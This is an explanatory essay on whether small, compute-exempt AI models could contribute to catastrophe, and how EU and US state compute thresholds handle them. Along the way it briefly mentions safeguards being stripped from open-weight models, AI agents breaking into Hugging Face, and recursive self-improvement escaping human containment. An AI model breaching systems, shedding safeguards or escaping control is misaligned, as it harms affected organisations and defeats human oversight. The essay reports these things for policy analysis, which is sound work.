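# Can small AI models pose catastrophic risk, and which models should be exempt from safety precautions?

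## What counts as a small model, a catastrophic risk and a threshold

A small AI model is one that is cheap to train or run. Lawmakers and AI companies often exempt such models from some or all safety duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release, because they judge the models too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. The heavier duties fall on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Exempting small models spares start-ups and university groups the cost of safety duties. People disagree about whether any exempt model could, now or in the future, contribute to mass deaths.

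People on both sides of that dispute tend to confuse three claims. The first is that a given model is safe, which someone can test. The second is that every model of its size is safe, which is much broader because it includes models that someone has altered or built for a narrow purpose. The third is that models of its size will stay safe, which is a forecast about training methods. A good test result for one model supports the first claim, gives some indirect support to the second, and is very weak evidence for the third.

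### Training, running and shrinking a model

A language model consists of many numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. During training, a computer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. For example, the Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate.

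There is a simple way to estimate training compute without any chip records. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set out the reasoning. Passing one token forward through the model costs about 2 operations per parameter. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice that, so 4 more. Training therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter per token:

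C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the text, but the omission rarely matters much. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Now take a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

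6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 16 times below the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and about 160 times below the threshold of 10^26 in the 2023 US executive order. One A100 running at its rated speed would need about 3,300 weeks. Real training runs reach only 20 to 60 percent of rated speed. At 40 percent, a thousand A100s would take about eight weeks. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations costs roughly $7 million, though they call their assumption about rental prices rather optimistic. At the same rate, training the 7-billion-parameter model would cost about $440,000, excluding salaries and experiments. These figures are approximate. Erben and colleagues found that estimates from the formula and estimates from chip usage differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is far too small to close a sixteenfold gap.

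Running a finished model is called inference, and inference compute is the number of operations this takes. Inference uses only the forward pass, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations for each token it produces. Memory usually limits home users more than compute does. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so this model takes up 14 GB. Quantisation means storing the parameters in fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. At 4 bits each, the parameters (also called weights) take up about 3.5 GB and fit on an ordinary laptop. Quantising a model after training doesn't change its training compute.

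A user can also get a better answer by using more inference compute. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe "inference-time scaling", in which a model generates intermediate steps before it answers, and they report particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a hundred attempts at 10,000 tokens each would take 1.4 × 10^16 operations, about one 45-millionth of the number used to train it. A count of training compute leaves out inference compute, which is one reason Erben and colleagues think the link between training compute and ability has weakened.

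A mixture-of-experts model routes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The parameters that help produce a given token, called active parameters, can therefore be far fewer than the total. N in the formula should count only active parameters, because they determine the number of operations per token. The user still has to store all the parameters.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. It can take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one such stage for Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent of the compute of the main run, though for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the training after the main run took about 20 percent of the budget. Even a small amount of extra training can produce large gains. They cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters went from 45 to 68 percent on a standard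 test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2 percent of its original compute. Smaller models still appear to be less flexible across subjects than larger ones, so the result is mainly evidence about narrow skills.

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. According to *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning doesn't change the cost of running a model, while distillation reduces it in proportion to the parameter count. But the teacher has to be trained first, and if the 7-billion-parameter model had learned from Llama 3.1 405B, training the teacher would have taken about 60 times as much compute as training the student.

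Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers need not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total, but they must count the compute used to generate training text that they keep private. With Llama 3.1 405B as the teacher, generating 100 billion tokens of such text would add about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 13 percent, to the student's total.

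A distilled model can only be trained from a large model that already exists, so any dangerous ability it copies appeared in the large model first. But anyone who has a copy of the distilled model can run it without the large one.

### Three senses of "small"

"Small" can mean that a model takes little compute to train, takes little compute to run, or is less capable than frontier models. These properties often occur together, but assuming that they always do leads to much loose reasoning. The figures in the table below follow from the estimates above. The first two rows describe unnamed models that the European Commission used as examples, and the mixture-of-experts model is hypothetical.

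| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Operations per token produced | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.2 billion | 0.3 GB |
| 3.8 billion parameters | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 7.6 billion | 1.9 GB |
| 7 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 14 billion | 3.5 GB |
| Mixture of experts, 100 billion parameters, 7 billion active | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 14 billion | 50 GB |
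| Llama 3.1 405B | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 810 billion | about 200 GB |

The model with 0.6 billion parameters took more compute to train than the one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. Which of the two is smaller therefore depends on whether size is measured by parameters or by training compute. The mixture-of-experts model matches the 7-billion-parameter model in training compute and in computation per token, but it needs 50 GB of memory, more than most laptops have.

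Papers define small models by different measures. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters, because such models increasingly run on cheap hardware. Despite the name, this definition is based on the hardware needed to run a model rather than the compute used to train it, so a "low-compute" model can still take a lot of compute to train. A model just under 30 billion parameters, trained on the 36 trillion tokens that some of the Commission's examples used, would take about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly two-thirds of the EU threshold.

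Unlike the other two senses of "small", "weaker than the frontier" is relative. A flagship model from a few years ago was expensive to train and remains expensive to run, but may trail today's best by a wide margin. Erben and colleagues argue for raising the EU threshold to 10^26 partly because the present one covers previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. But the frontier moves, while the ability someone would need to cause a given disaster stays roughly the same unless defences improve, so a model well behind the frontier can still provide that ability.

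Size is also separate from access. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, may be small or very large. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is open-weight and above the EU threshold. Once a model's weights are released, the developer can't take back the copies, and anyone with a copy and modest hardware can fine-tune it.

### Ordinary, catastrophic and existential harm

Most of the harm done with AI so far resembles crime and abuse that existed before it. Bengio and colleagues report that the use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery is well documented, although data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Such harms can ruin lives, but catastrophic harm means mass deaths or comparable damage, for instance from an engineered pathogen or a long failure of critical infrastructure. Existential harm is narrower still, and means human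 extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. A pandemic that killed tens of millions would be catastrophic but not existential.

The evidence becomes sparser along that scale. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) wrote that AI systems may already make cybercriminals more productive, that future systems might raise the risk of terrorists acquiring biological weapons, and that escape from human control was a more speculative concern. Researchers have studied the second and third risks a good deal in the two years since, but each level still needs its own evidence.

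Writers on small models do not always respect this. Puri estimated the computing power that disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns would need with models under 30 billion parameters. He found that ten Nvidia V100 chips, an older type that sells second-hand, would cover the upper estimates for all of them. He grants that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough to carry the campaigns out. Even if they are, the finding concerns fraud and deception. A phishing campaign needs large quantities of plausible text, which is what language models are best at, whereas an attack with a pathogen also needs materials, laboratory skill and a series of steps that each have to work. Evidence that a small model can run a phishing campaign is therefore weak evidence about whether it could help with a pathogen attack. Being useless for fraud doesn't show that a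 model is safe either, because a model that can't write an email might still be trained to do something dangerous in a specialised field.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

In this debate, a threshold is a value above which a regulator or company requires extra safety measures. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three types of threshold by what they measure, and give each a different purpose.

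A compute threshold is an amount of training compute. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. But some researchers call training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk and want compute thresholds used only as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a model shows in tests, such as the ability to give someone workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. When a model crosses the threshold, the developer is meant to strengthen its safeguards, or pause until it has done so. Testing costs more than counting the operations used in training, and it has to wait until there is a model to test.

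A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Other industries use them routinely. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI company could set a limit on how much a release may raise the chance that a terrorist obtains a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the ideal basis for a decision, but think nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably enough to depend on them.

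They propose that a company or regulator work backward from the level of risk it considers acceptable. It first sets that limit, then maps the routes by which a model could lead to harm. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the risk from a route would exceed the limit, and day-to-day decisions rest mainly on this threshold. They also criticise companies for asking whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm while neglecting how likely that is, which can make thresholds stricter than necessary.

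Using more than one measure makes sense because compute is only loosely connected to danger. Heim and Koessler explain that more training compute tends to mean fewer prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. How much risk a given ability creates depends heavily on factors outside the model, such as how many malicious people have access to it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared. An unchanged model can therefore become more or less dangerous over time.

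For small models, it matters a great deal whether a compute threshold is used to decide which models need testing or which models are safe. A developer whose harmless model is wrongly flagged runs some unnecessary tests, which reveal the mistake. But if the law exempts every model below the threshold, nobody has to run the tests that would show one of them to be dangerous. Koessler and colleagues say that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead, and a blanket exemption below a threshold comes close to using them that way. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds as a first filter, accept that certain low-compute models could present significant risks, and expect other regulation to address some of these risks.

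## The case that today's small models are safe to release

The simplest defence of an exemption is that the models it covers can't cause a catastrophe at present, and that releasing them does some good. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who trained language models on donated computing time, made this case early and in unusual detail. The models it was defending were then among the largest anyone could download but would count as small today, so its argument is now relevant to the kind of model that exemptions usually cover.

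### EleutherAI's argument

In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and let outsiders use the model only through a commercial service. EleutherAI set out to build something similar and give the weights away. After repeated questions about safety, Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, explained the plan in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*

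He argued first that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Someone who can only send text to a company's server can't do that work. Small models aren't always enough, because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples, become noticeable only in larger ones. EleutherAI also took seriously the possibility that the first AI to transform society would be a scaled-up version of the models it was already training.

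The next premise is that GPT-3 existed and no malicious AI had taken over, which made EleutherAI "quite confident that models of this scale are not world-endingly dangerous". Researchers therefore had time to study such models before more dangerous ones arrived.

EleutherAI then argued that release would add little harm. It thought more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 came from OpenAI publishing the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. OpenAI had estimated its lead over imitators at about six months at best, and several well-funded groups had already trained their own large models. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1 percent of actors would do more than 99 percent of the harm. It expected those actors to get the technology anyway, so it thought secrecy would mainly keep everyone else from studying it and preparing defences. On disinformation,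 Leahy compared language models to Photoshop and argued that banning the software or the study of it was never the answer to doctored images.

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do. Leahy's example was a model with a quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3. The argument for release therefore applies only to sizes that somebody else has already tried.

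A year later the group published a model with 20 billion parameters and a longer defence. Black, Biderman and colleagues (*GPT-NeoX-20B*, 2022) described it as the largest dense language model with public weights that they knew of ("dense" means that every parameter helps produce every token). They didn't think anyone needed to align this particular model, or make its goals match what people want, but they offered it for experiments that might carry over to later systems. For instance, researchers could look for deceptive processes inside it, or test whether what it had absorbed about human values could help train other systems. Earlier open models had already let researchers study how models memorise their training text and where they store facts.

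Black and colleagues also expected the release to do little to speed up the race to more powerful AI, because the organisations pushing hardest already had better models and the most valuable knowledge, that scaling up works, was already public. EleutherAI repeated the point in a comment on a post by Hobbhahn and Räuker about whether safety work accelerates AI, describing its models as "far behind the frontier". This fits the results on a set of trivia questions, where GPT-NeoX-20B answered 26 percent correctly without examples, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, although it did better than GPT-3 at subtracting two-digit numbers. In the same discussion, someone replied that researchers with no interest in safety would also benefit from access to the models.

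The research argument is sound, but it supports access for researchers rather than release to everyone. A company could share its weights with vetted groups under contract. Black and colleagues had a practical answer, which was that in 2022 companies restricted access so heavily that independent researchers often could not do the work.

I find the premise about well-funded actors the weakest of the four when the question is catastrophe.

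Training GPT-NeoX-20B took 96 A100 chips about 76 days, but two high-end gaming graphics cards were enough to run it. Releasing the model therefore gives almost nothing to a government, which could have paid for the training anyway, but it gives a person with two graphics cards a model they could never have trained. Black and colleagues counted this as a reason to publish, since most of the benefit goes to people with little funding. Their reasoning is fairly convincing for state disinformation but much less so for biological weapons, where part of the fear is that a small group without much money could kill a great many people.

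### What GPT-3's record can show

EleutherAI drew its conclusion about survival from the absence of an AI takeover. That absence is evidence about existential risk and about whether a model will cause disaster unprompted in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because a model could be capable of helping with an attack for years before anyone with the motive and materials tried to use it for one.

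A short record without disasters is also weak evidence statistically. Suppose that a model would cause catastrophes at random, at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in t years is then

P(none) = e^(−rt)

If catastrophes occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(-rt), which falls below 5 percent only when rt exceeds about 3. One year without a catastrophe therefore rules out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only rates above three a year. Six such years would rule out only rates above one every two years, and no society would accept a catastrophe every two years.

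EleutherAI's confidence was still reasonable, because people had seen what GPT-3 could and couldn't do. In the results Black and colleagues collected, GPT-3 added two three-digit numbers correctly 34 percent of the time without examples, and two five-digit numbers less than 1 percent of the time. A system that fails at such sums is unlikely to be able to take over the world. But this argument relies on measured ability, not on the number of parameters.

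OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights and ran the model on its own service, so it could have cut off a user or withdrawn the model if something had gone wrong. EleutherAI was proposing to give up that control, and a good record under supervision is only partial evidence about what happens when strangers can retrain the model in private.

The larger difficulty is the phrase "of this scale". Black and colleagues trained GPT-NeoX-20B on about 470 billion tokens, which by the formula in the previous section comes to

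6 × (20 × 10^9) × (4.7 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP

Training a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 32 times as much computation, and training one with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would take about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. Developers can further widen the gap between models of equal size with better training text, additional training on a narrow skill, more computation per answer, and tools such as a web browser or the ability to run code. GPT-3's record doesn't cover any of these changes.

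A narrower version of the premise still holds. If people have widely used a model with public weights and modern tools for some time, and it has given attackers no serious help, another model that is no more capable in any dangerous field is probably safe to release. This would cover most small models published today, since stronger open models already exist. But someone has to compare the two models' abilities, and a blanket exemption removes the duty to do so.

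### GPT-2 and the argument from precedent

The debate over release began before GPT-3. In 2019 OpenAI built GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the company worried that people would use the model for impersonation, misleading news and spam. It held back the full model and published a smaller version with a technical description, then released larger versions in steps, an approach called staged release.

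Leahy, then an undergraduate, spent about two weeks that year making a copy of the full model and planned to publish it. People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, persuaded him not to because it would set a bad precedent. Their objection applies even if GPT-2 was harmless. A laboratory that withholds a harmless model loses little and gets some practice in restraint. If outsiders publish a copy each time, laboratories will conclude that withholding models is pointless, and may not try it with a dangerous one.

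*OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University, described how they had replicated OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. They published their weights before OpenAI released its own, and pointed out that a strategy of delay relies on the model being hard to replicate. OpenAI released the full model later in 2019. Other groups had published larger models by then, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule, partly to set a precedent by giving the field a test case of a complete staged release.

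*Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis on how AI researchers control access to their work, argues that staged release depends on coordination. The events at Brown support this, since it took only one group outside the arrangement to defeat it. The cost of copying also fell quickly. By 2024, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for around $20, according to Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Willison was commenting on an essay by Jack Clark, who had worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2. Clark concluded that someone can correctly predict how people will misuse a technology but be wrong about when.

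Withholding a small model can therefore at best delay access to its capabilities, and for GPT-2 the delay was a matter of months. That weakens the objection from precedent for any model that others can cheaply copy. The objection still has some force as a point about habits, because publishing a safe model after a deliberate decision sets a different precedent from publishing it by default. Leahy seems to have accepted the objection in part. Conjecture, the AI safety company he later co-founded, chose not to publish its models by default, with exceptions considered case by case. The company added in its announcement that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything.

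### Weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistake by blocking a user, adding a filter or switching the model off, but it can't do any of this for released copies. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and thousands of these altered versions are already online, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* Even so, each developer decides alone whether to publish a model, and there is no shared standard for that decision.

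Wrongly publishing a harmful model is a worse mistake than wrongly holding back a harmless one, because the developer can publish the harmless model later but can't undo a release. The developer also has to judge what the model could do in the future, since the tools, hardware and retraining methods around it keep improving even though the weights stay the same. Developers can test for some of this, as OpenAI attempted before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models, but they can't test for methods that nobody has invented.

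Defenders of small models reasonably reply that old models become irrelevant. Nobody can withdraw GPT-NeoX-20B now, but that hardly matters because malicious users have far better models to choose from. The permanent release of a weak general-purpose model adds risk only while the model is among the best available for some harmful task, and many small models never are.

The argument that a new model is only slightly stronger than those already public works better for a single release than for a long series. Each developer can make it truthfully, but after twenty such releases the public has a model much stronger than the first, and no developer has had to defend the whole increase. Someone therefore has to compare each model with a fixed level of danger as well as with the previous release.

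### The open-weights dispute of 2026

In July 2026 the argument spread from research groups to most of the technology industry. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, prompted the change. Its performance came close to that of the best American models and alarmed Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, amid reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 70 organisations signed at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. EleutherAI is among the signatories.

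The signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. On safety, they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws that a company that keeps its models closed would miss. They mention smaller models only as a way to save money, with organisations using "efficient, specialized models" for everyday tasks and frontier models for the hardest ones.

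The usual case for exempting small models is that they are too weak to help an attacker. The signatories argue almost the opposite, that open models should be strong enough to help a defender. In cybersecurity, the same skills often serve both. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked part of the investigation, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. The incident shows that open models can be useful to defenders, but it doesn't show whether attackers gain more.

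Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's behalf three days after the letter's date. He denied ever having sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access generally favours defenders. His main counterexample was biology. He feared that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while building defences would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

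The two sides disagree less about small models than the publicity suggested. Amodei rejects the letter's claims about defence but still favours an exemption for weak models. Someone who accepts those claims has some reason to think ordinary small models are safe too, since most are weaker than Kimi K3. That reasoning doesn't extend to a small model built for one dangerous field, which could outperform a much larger general model in that field. Both sides also have clear commercial interests. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest had taken over the discussion and hidden its real difficulties.

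Two later defences of open models rest on their distance from the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that closed models are roughly six months ahead, and argues that this lead would give society time to prepare if an open model posed a threat of takeover. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026), who discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues for stopping frontier development but sees no need to ban open models. He thinks the main danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems until people can no longer contain them. He argues that current open-weight models are neither intelligent enough nor able to work for long enough to start that process, and that laboratories behind the frontier lack the computing power to start it with them.

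His argument is persuasive about that route to catastrophe, and it applies more strongly to small models than to large ones. But it depends on self-improvement needing a great deal of computing power. Misusing a finished model needs very little, so the argument does not apply to the risk of a pathogen or a cyberattack.

The programmer who writes as antirez addressed misuse more directly in July. He argued that if a model has little training in a dangerous field, it is hard to make it dangerous by giving it documents, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. He concluded that open models could not yet pose that kind of danger, but thought they soon could if progress continued. A legislator who relied on his judgement would need to recheck it with each generation of models.

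## The case for exempting models below a training-compute line

According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. No regulator could test them all for dangerous abilities, and requiring developers to test each one would mostly burden students, hobbyists and small firms. A regulator therefore needs a way to decide which models to examine without testing them first. The most developed proposal is to apply the heavier duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

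### Why compute makes a usable first filter

Heim and Koessler start from scaling laws, the measured relationships that link training compute to ability. They connect ability to risk in two ways. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, which makes any failure more harmful. Wider use and reliance matter little for a pathogen attack, where one user is enough.

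They also argue that a compute line is practical to enforce. Developers plan their compute before training starts, so a regulator can learn of a large model before it exists. The companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute was used without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the line will usually end up with a weaker model, which is part of what the rule was meant to achieve.

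Compute also costs money, so a compute line is roughly a budget line. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that a 10^26 FLOP training run costs around $100 million. They counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 above 10^24. A university group can't cross lines like these by accident, and a regulator with a modest staff could track every organisation that crosses them.

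Heim and Koessler accept that some measures track danger better than raw training compute, including risk estimates, tests of ability, and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for improvements in training methods. But these are much harder to measure, and the number of users is unknown until after release. A first filter has to be easy to apply early, and they think only compute currently meets that requirement.

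Proponents want to use the compute threshold to inform regulators about what companies are building and to make those companies pay for risk assessments. The results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. If precautions required because of compute alone turn out to be unnecessary, developers should be able to drop them.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, mainly from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, reach the same view in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They call a compute threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and want a procedure for updating it, because better algorithms could sharply reduce the compute that an advanced model needs. Heim is an author of both papers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

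These are good reasons to examine models above the line first. They justify exempting the models below it only if dangerous ones are rare there or a second mechanism catches them. The European Union has such a mechanism, at least on paper.

### How the European Union sorts models

The EU's AI Act places light duties on general-purpose AI models and heavier duties on those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. Compute is a factor in both classifications but does not decide either on its own.

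For the lower category, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can produce language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical for a model with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. It had proposed a different figure, based partly on models below 10^23, but changed it because academic and non-profit groups had trained those models purely for research.

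A model's generality overrides its training compute in deciding whether it counts as general-purpose. A model that only plays chess, forecasts weather or transcribes speech doesn't count even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model can count even below the 10^23 line. A model built for one dangerous field could therefore fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however much compute was used to train it. The revoked US executive order of 2023 partly addressed this problem by setting a separate, lower line for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

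Only the upper category brings safety duties. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this figure. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

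Article 52 lets the developer contest the presumption. The Commission takes this to mean showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If it agrees, the developer must notify it again when the relevant facts change substantially.

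The Commission can also treat a model below the line as if it were above it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. This power makes the EU's line a filter rather than a blanket exemption, but the power has two weaknesses when applied to small models.

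The Commission has not hurried to develop the criteria for designating models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported in February that an internal document had moved them down the list of priorities.

The other is the legal standard, which requires the Commission to find that a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models before designating it. The Commission says this level is not fixed and expects it to rise. A small model that matched the best model of three years ago, including its dangerous abilities, would therefore be harder to designate than the older model was at the time. The Commission would probably have to base its case on the word "impact".

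Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that anyone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original figure is unknown, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold. When a developer shrinks or retrains its own model, however, the Commission generally treats everything that follows from the same large training run as one model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger originals were.

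### The American state laws

The United States has no general federal training-compute line. The 2023 executive order required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the compute cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, asking in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks.

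A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which keeps the compute line and adds a revenue threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those the developer later uses to fine-tune or otherwise materially modify it. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it at release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

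New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures in its final amended form: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also combines a compute test with a revenue test.

The revenue test also means that a start-up can cross the compute line and still avoid the heaviest duties. Neither test measures what a model can do. California has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model that falls below the line. Instead, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

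### One model under each law

The first section's model, with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Suppose a company releases it as a general-purpose chatbot.

The model's training compute is about six times the EU's line for general-purpose models and a sixteenth of its line for systemic risk. The company must keep technical documentation up to date, give the relevant parts to firms that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If it releases the model without charge under a free and open-source licence, and makes the weights and the main technical information public, it is exempt from the documentation duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

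None of these duties requires the company to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. The Commission can request information about a general-purpose model or evaluate it, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules with fines, but it would first need a reason to single out this model.

The model was trained with about 1/160 of the compute threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so neither law imposes any duty on its developer for this model, whatever the company's revenue.

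Suppose someone fine-tunes the model on a narrow set of technical texts, using 1 percent of the original compute. That is 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about one thirty-third of the amount at which the EU would treat them as a developer in their own right. Even a modification above that amount would bring only the paperwork duties, because the original model never had systemic risk.

### Getting more ability from less counted compute

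The main technical objection is that a low compute count no longer guarantees a weak model. Pistillo and Villalobos, who defend compute thresholds, examined four ways to make a model more capable without adding much to its compute count, and proposed a remedy for each. They wrote when the US executive order was still in force, but California and New York use the same figure, so the proposals apply there too.

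Supporters of thresholds disagree about whether to count the compute used for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would exclude it. They point out that scaling laws describe the main training run, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute, and that regulators couldn't track every developer who adapts a model. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main run can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, the 7-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold.

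Supporters of a compute line could reply that larger models also benefit from the improvements that make small models more capable, so compute still ranks models in roughly the right order. That is a fair defence of using compute to find the most capable models. It is less reassuring if the concern is models reaching a fixed level of danger, because the same improvements bring smaller models closer to that level.

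Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They derive the figure from published data on how error falls as compute rises, where the error is proportional to C^(−0.15). The error measurements vary by about 1 percent by chance, so they look for a fall of 2 percent before concluding that a model has really improved. The necessary increase in compute is

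0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they round up. This is a sensible way to detect a general improvement. It says very little about narrow skills, and they themselves cite a case in which extra training with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute greatly improved a model's performance on particular tasks.

Their second technique is reusing an existing model, mainly through distillation. They estimate that a student model can need as little as a tenth of the compute its teacher did. They suggest that a regulator could either apply the full duties to any student whose teacher was above the line or lower the line tenfold for distilled models.

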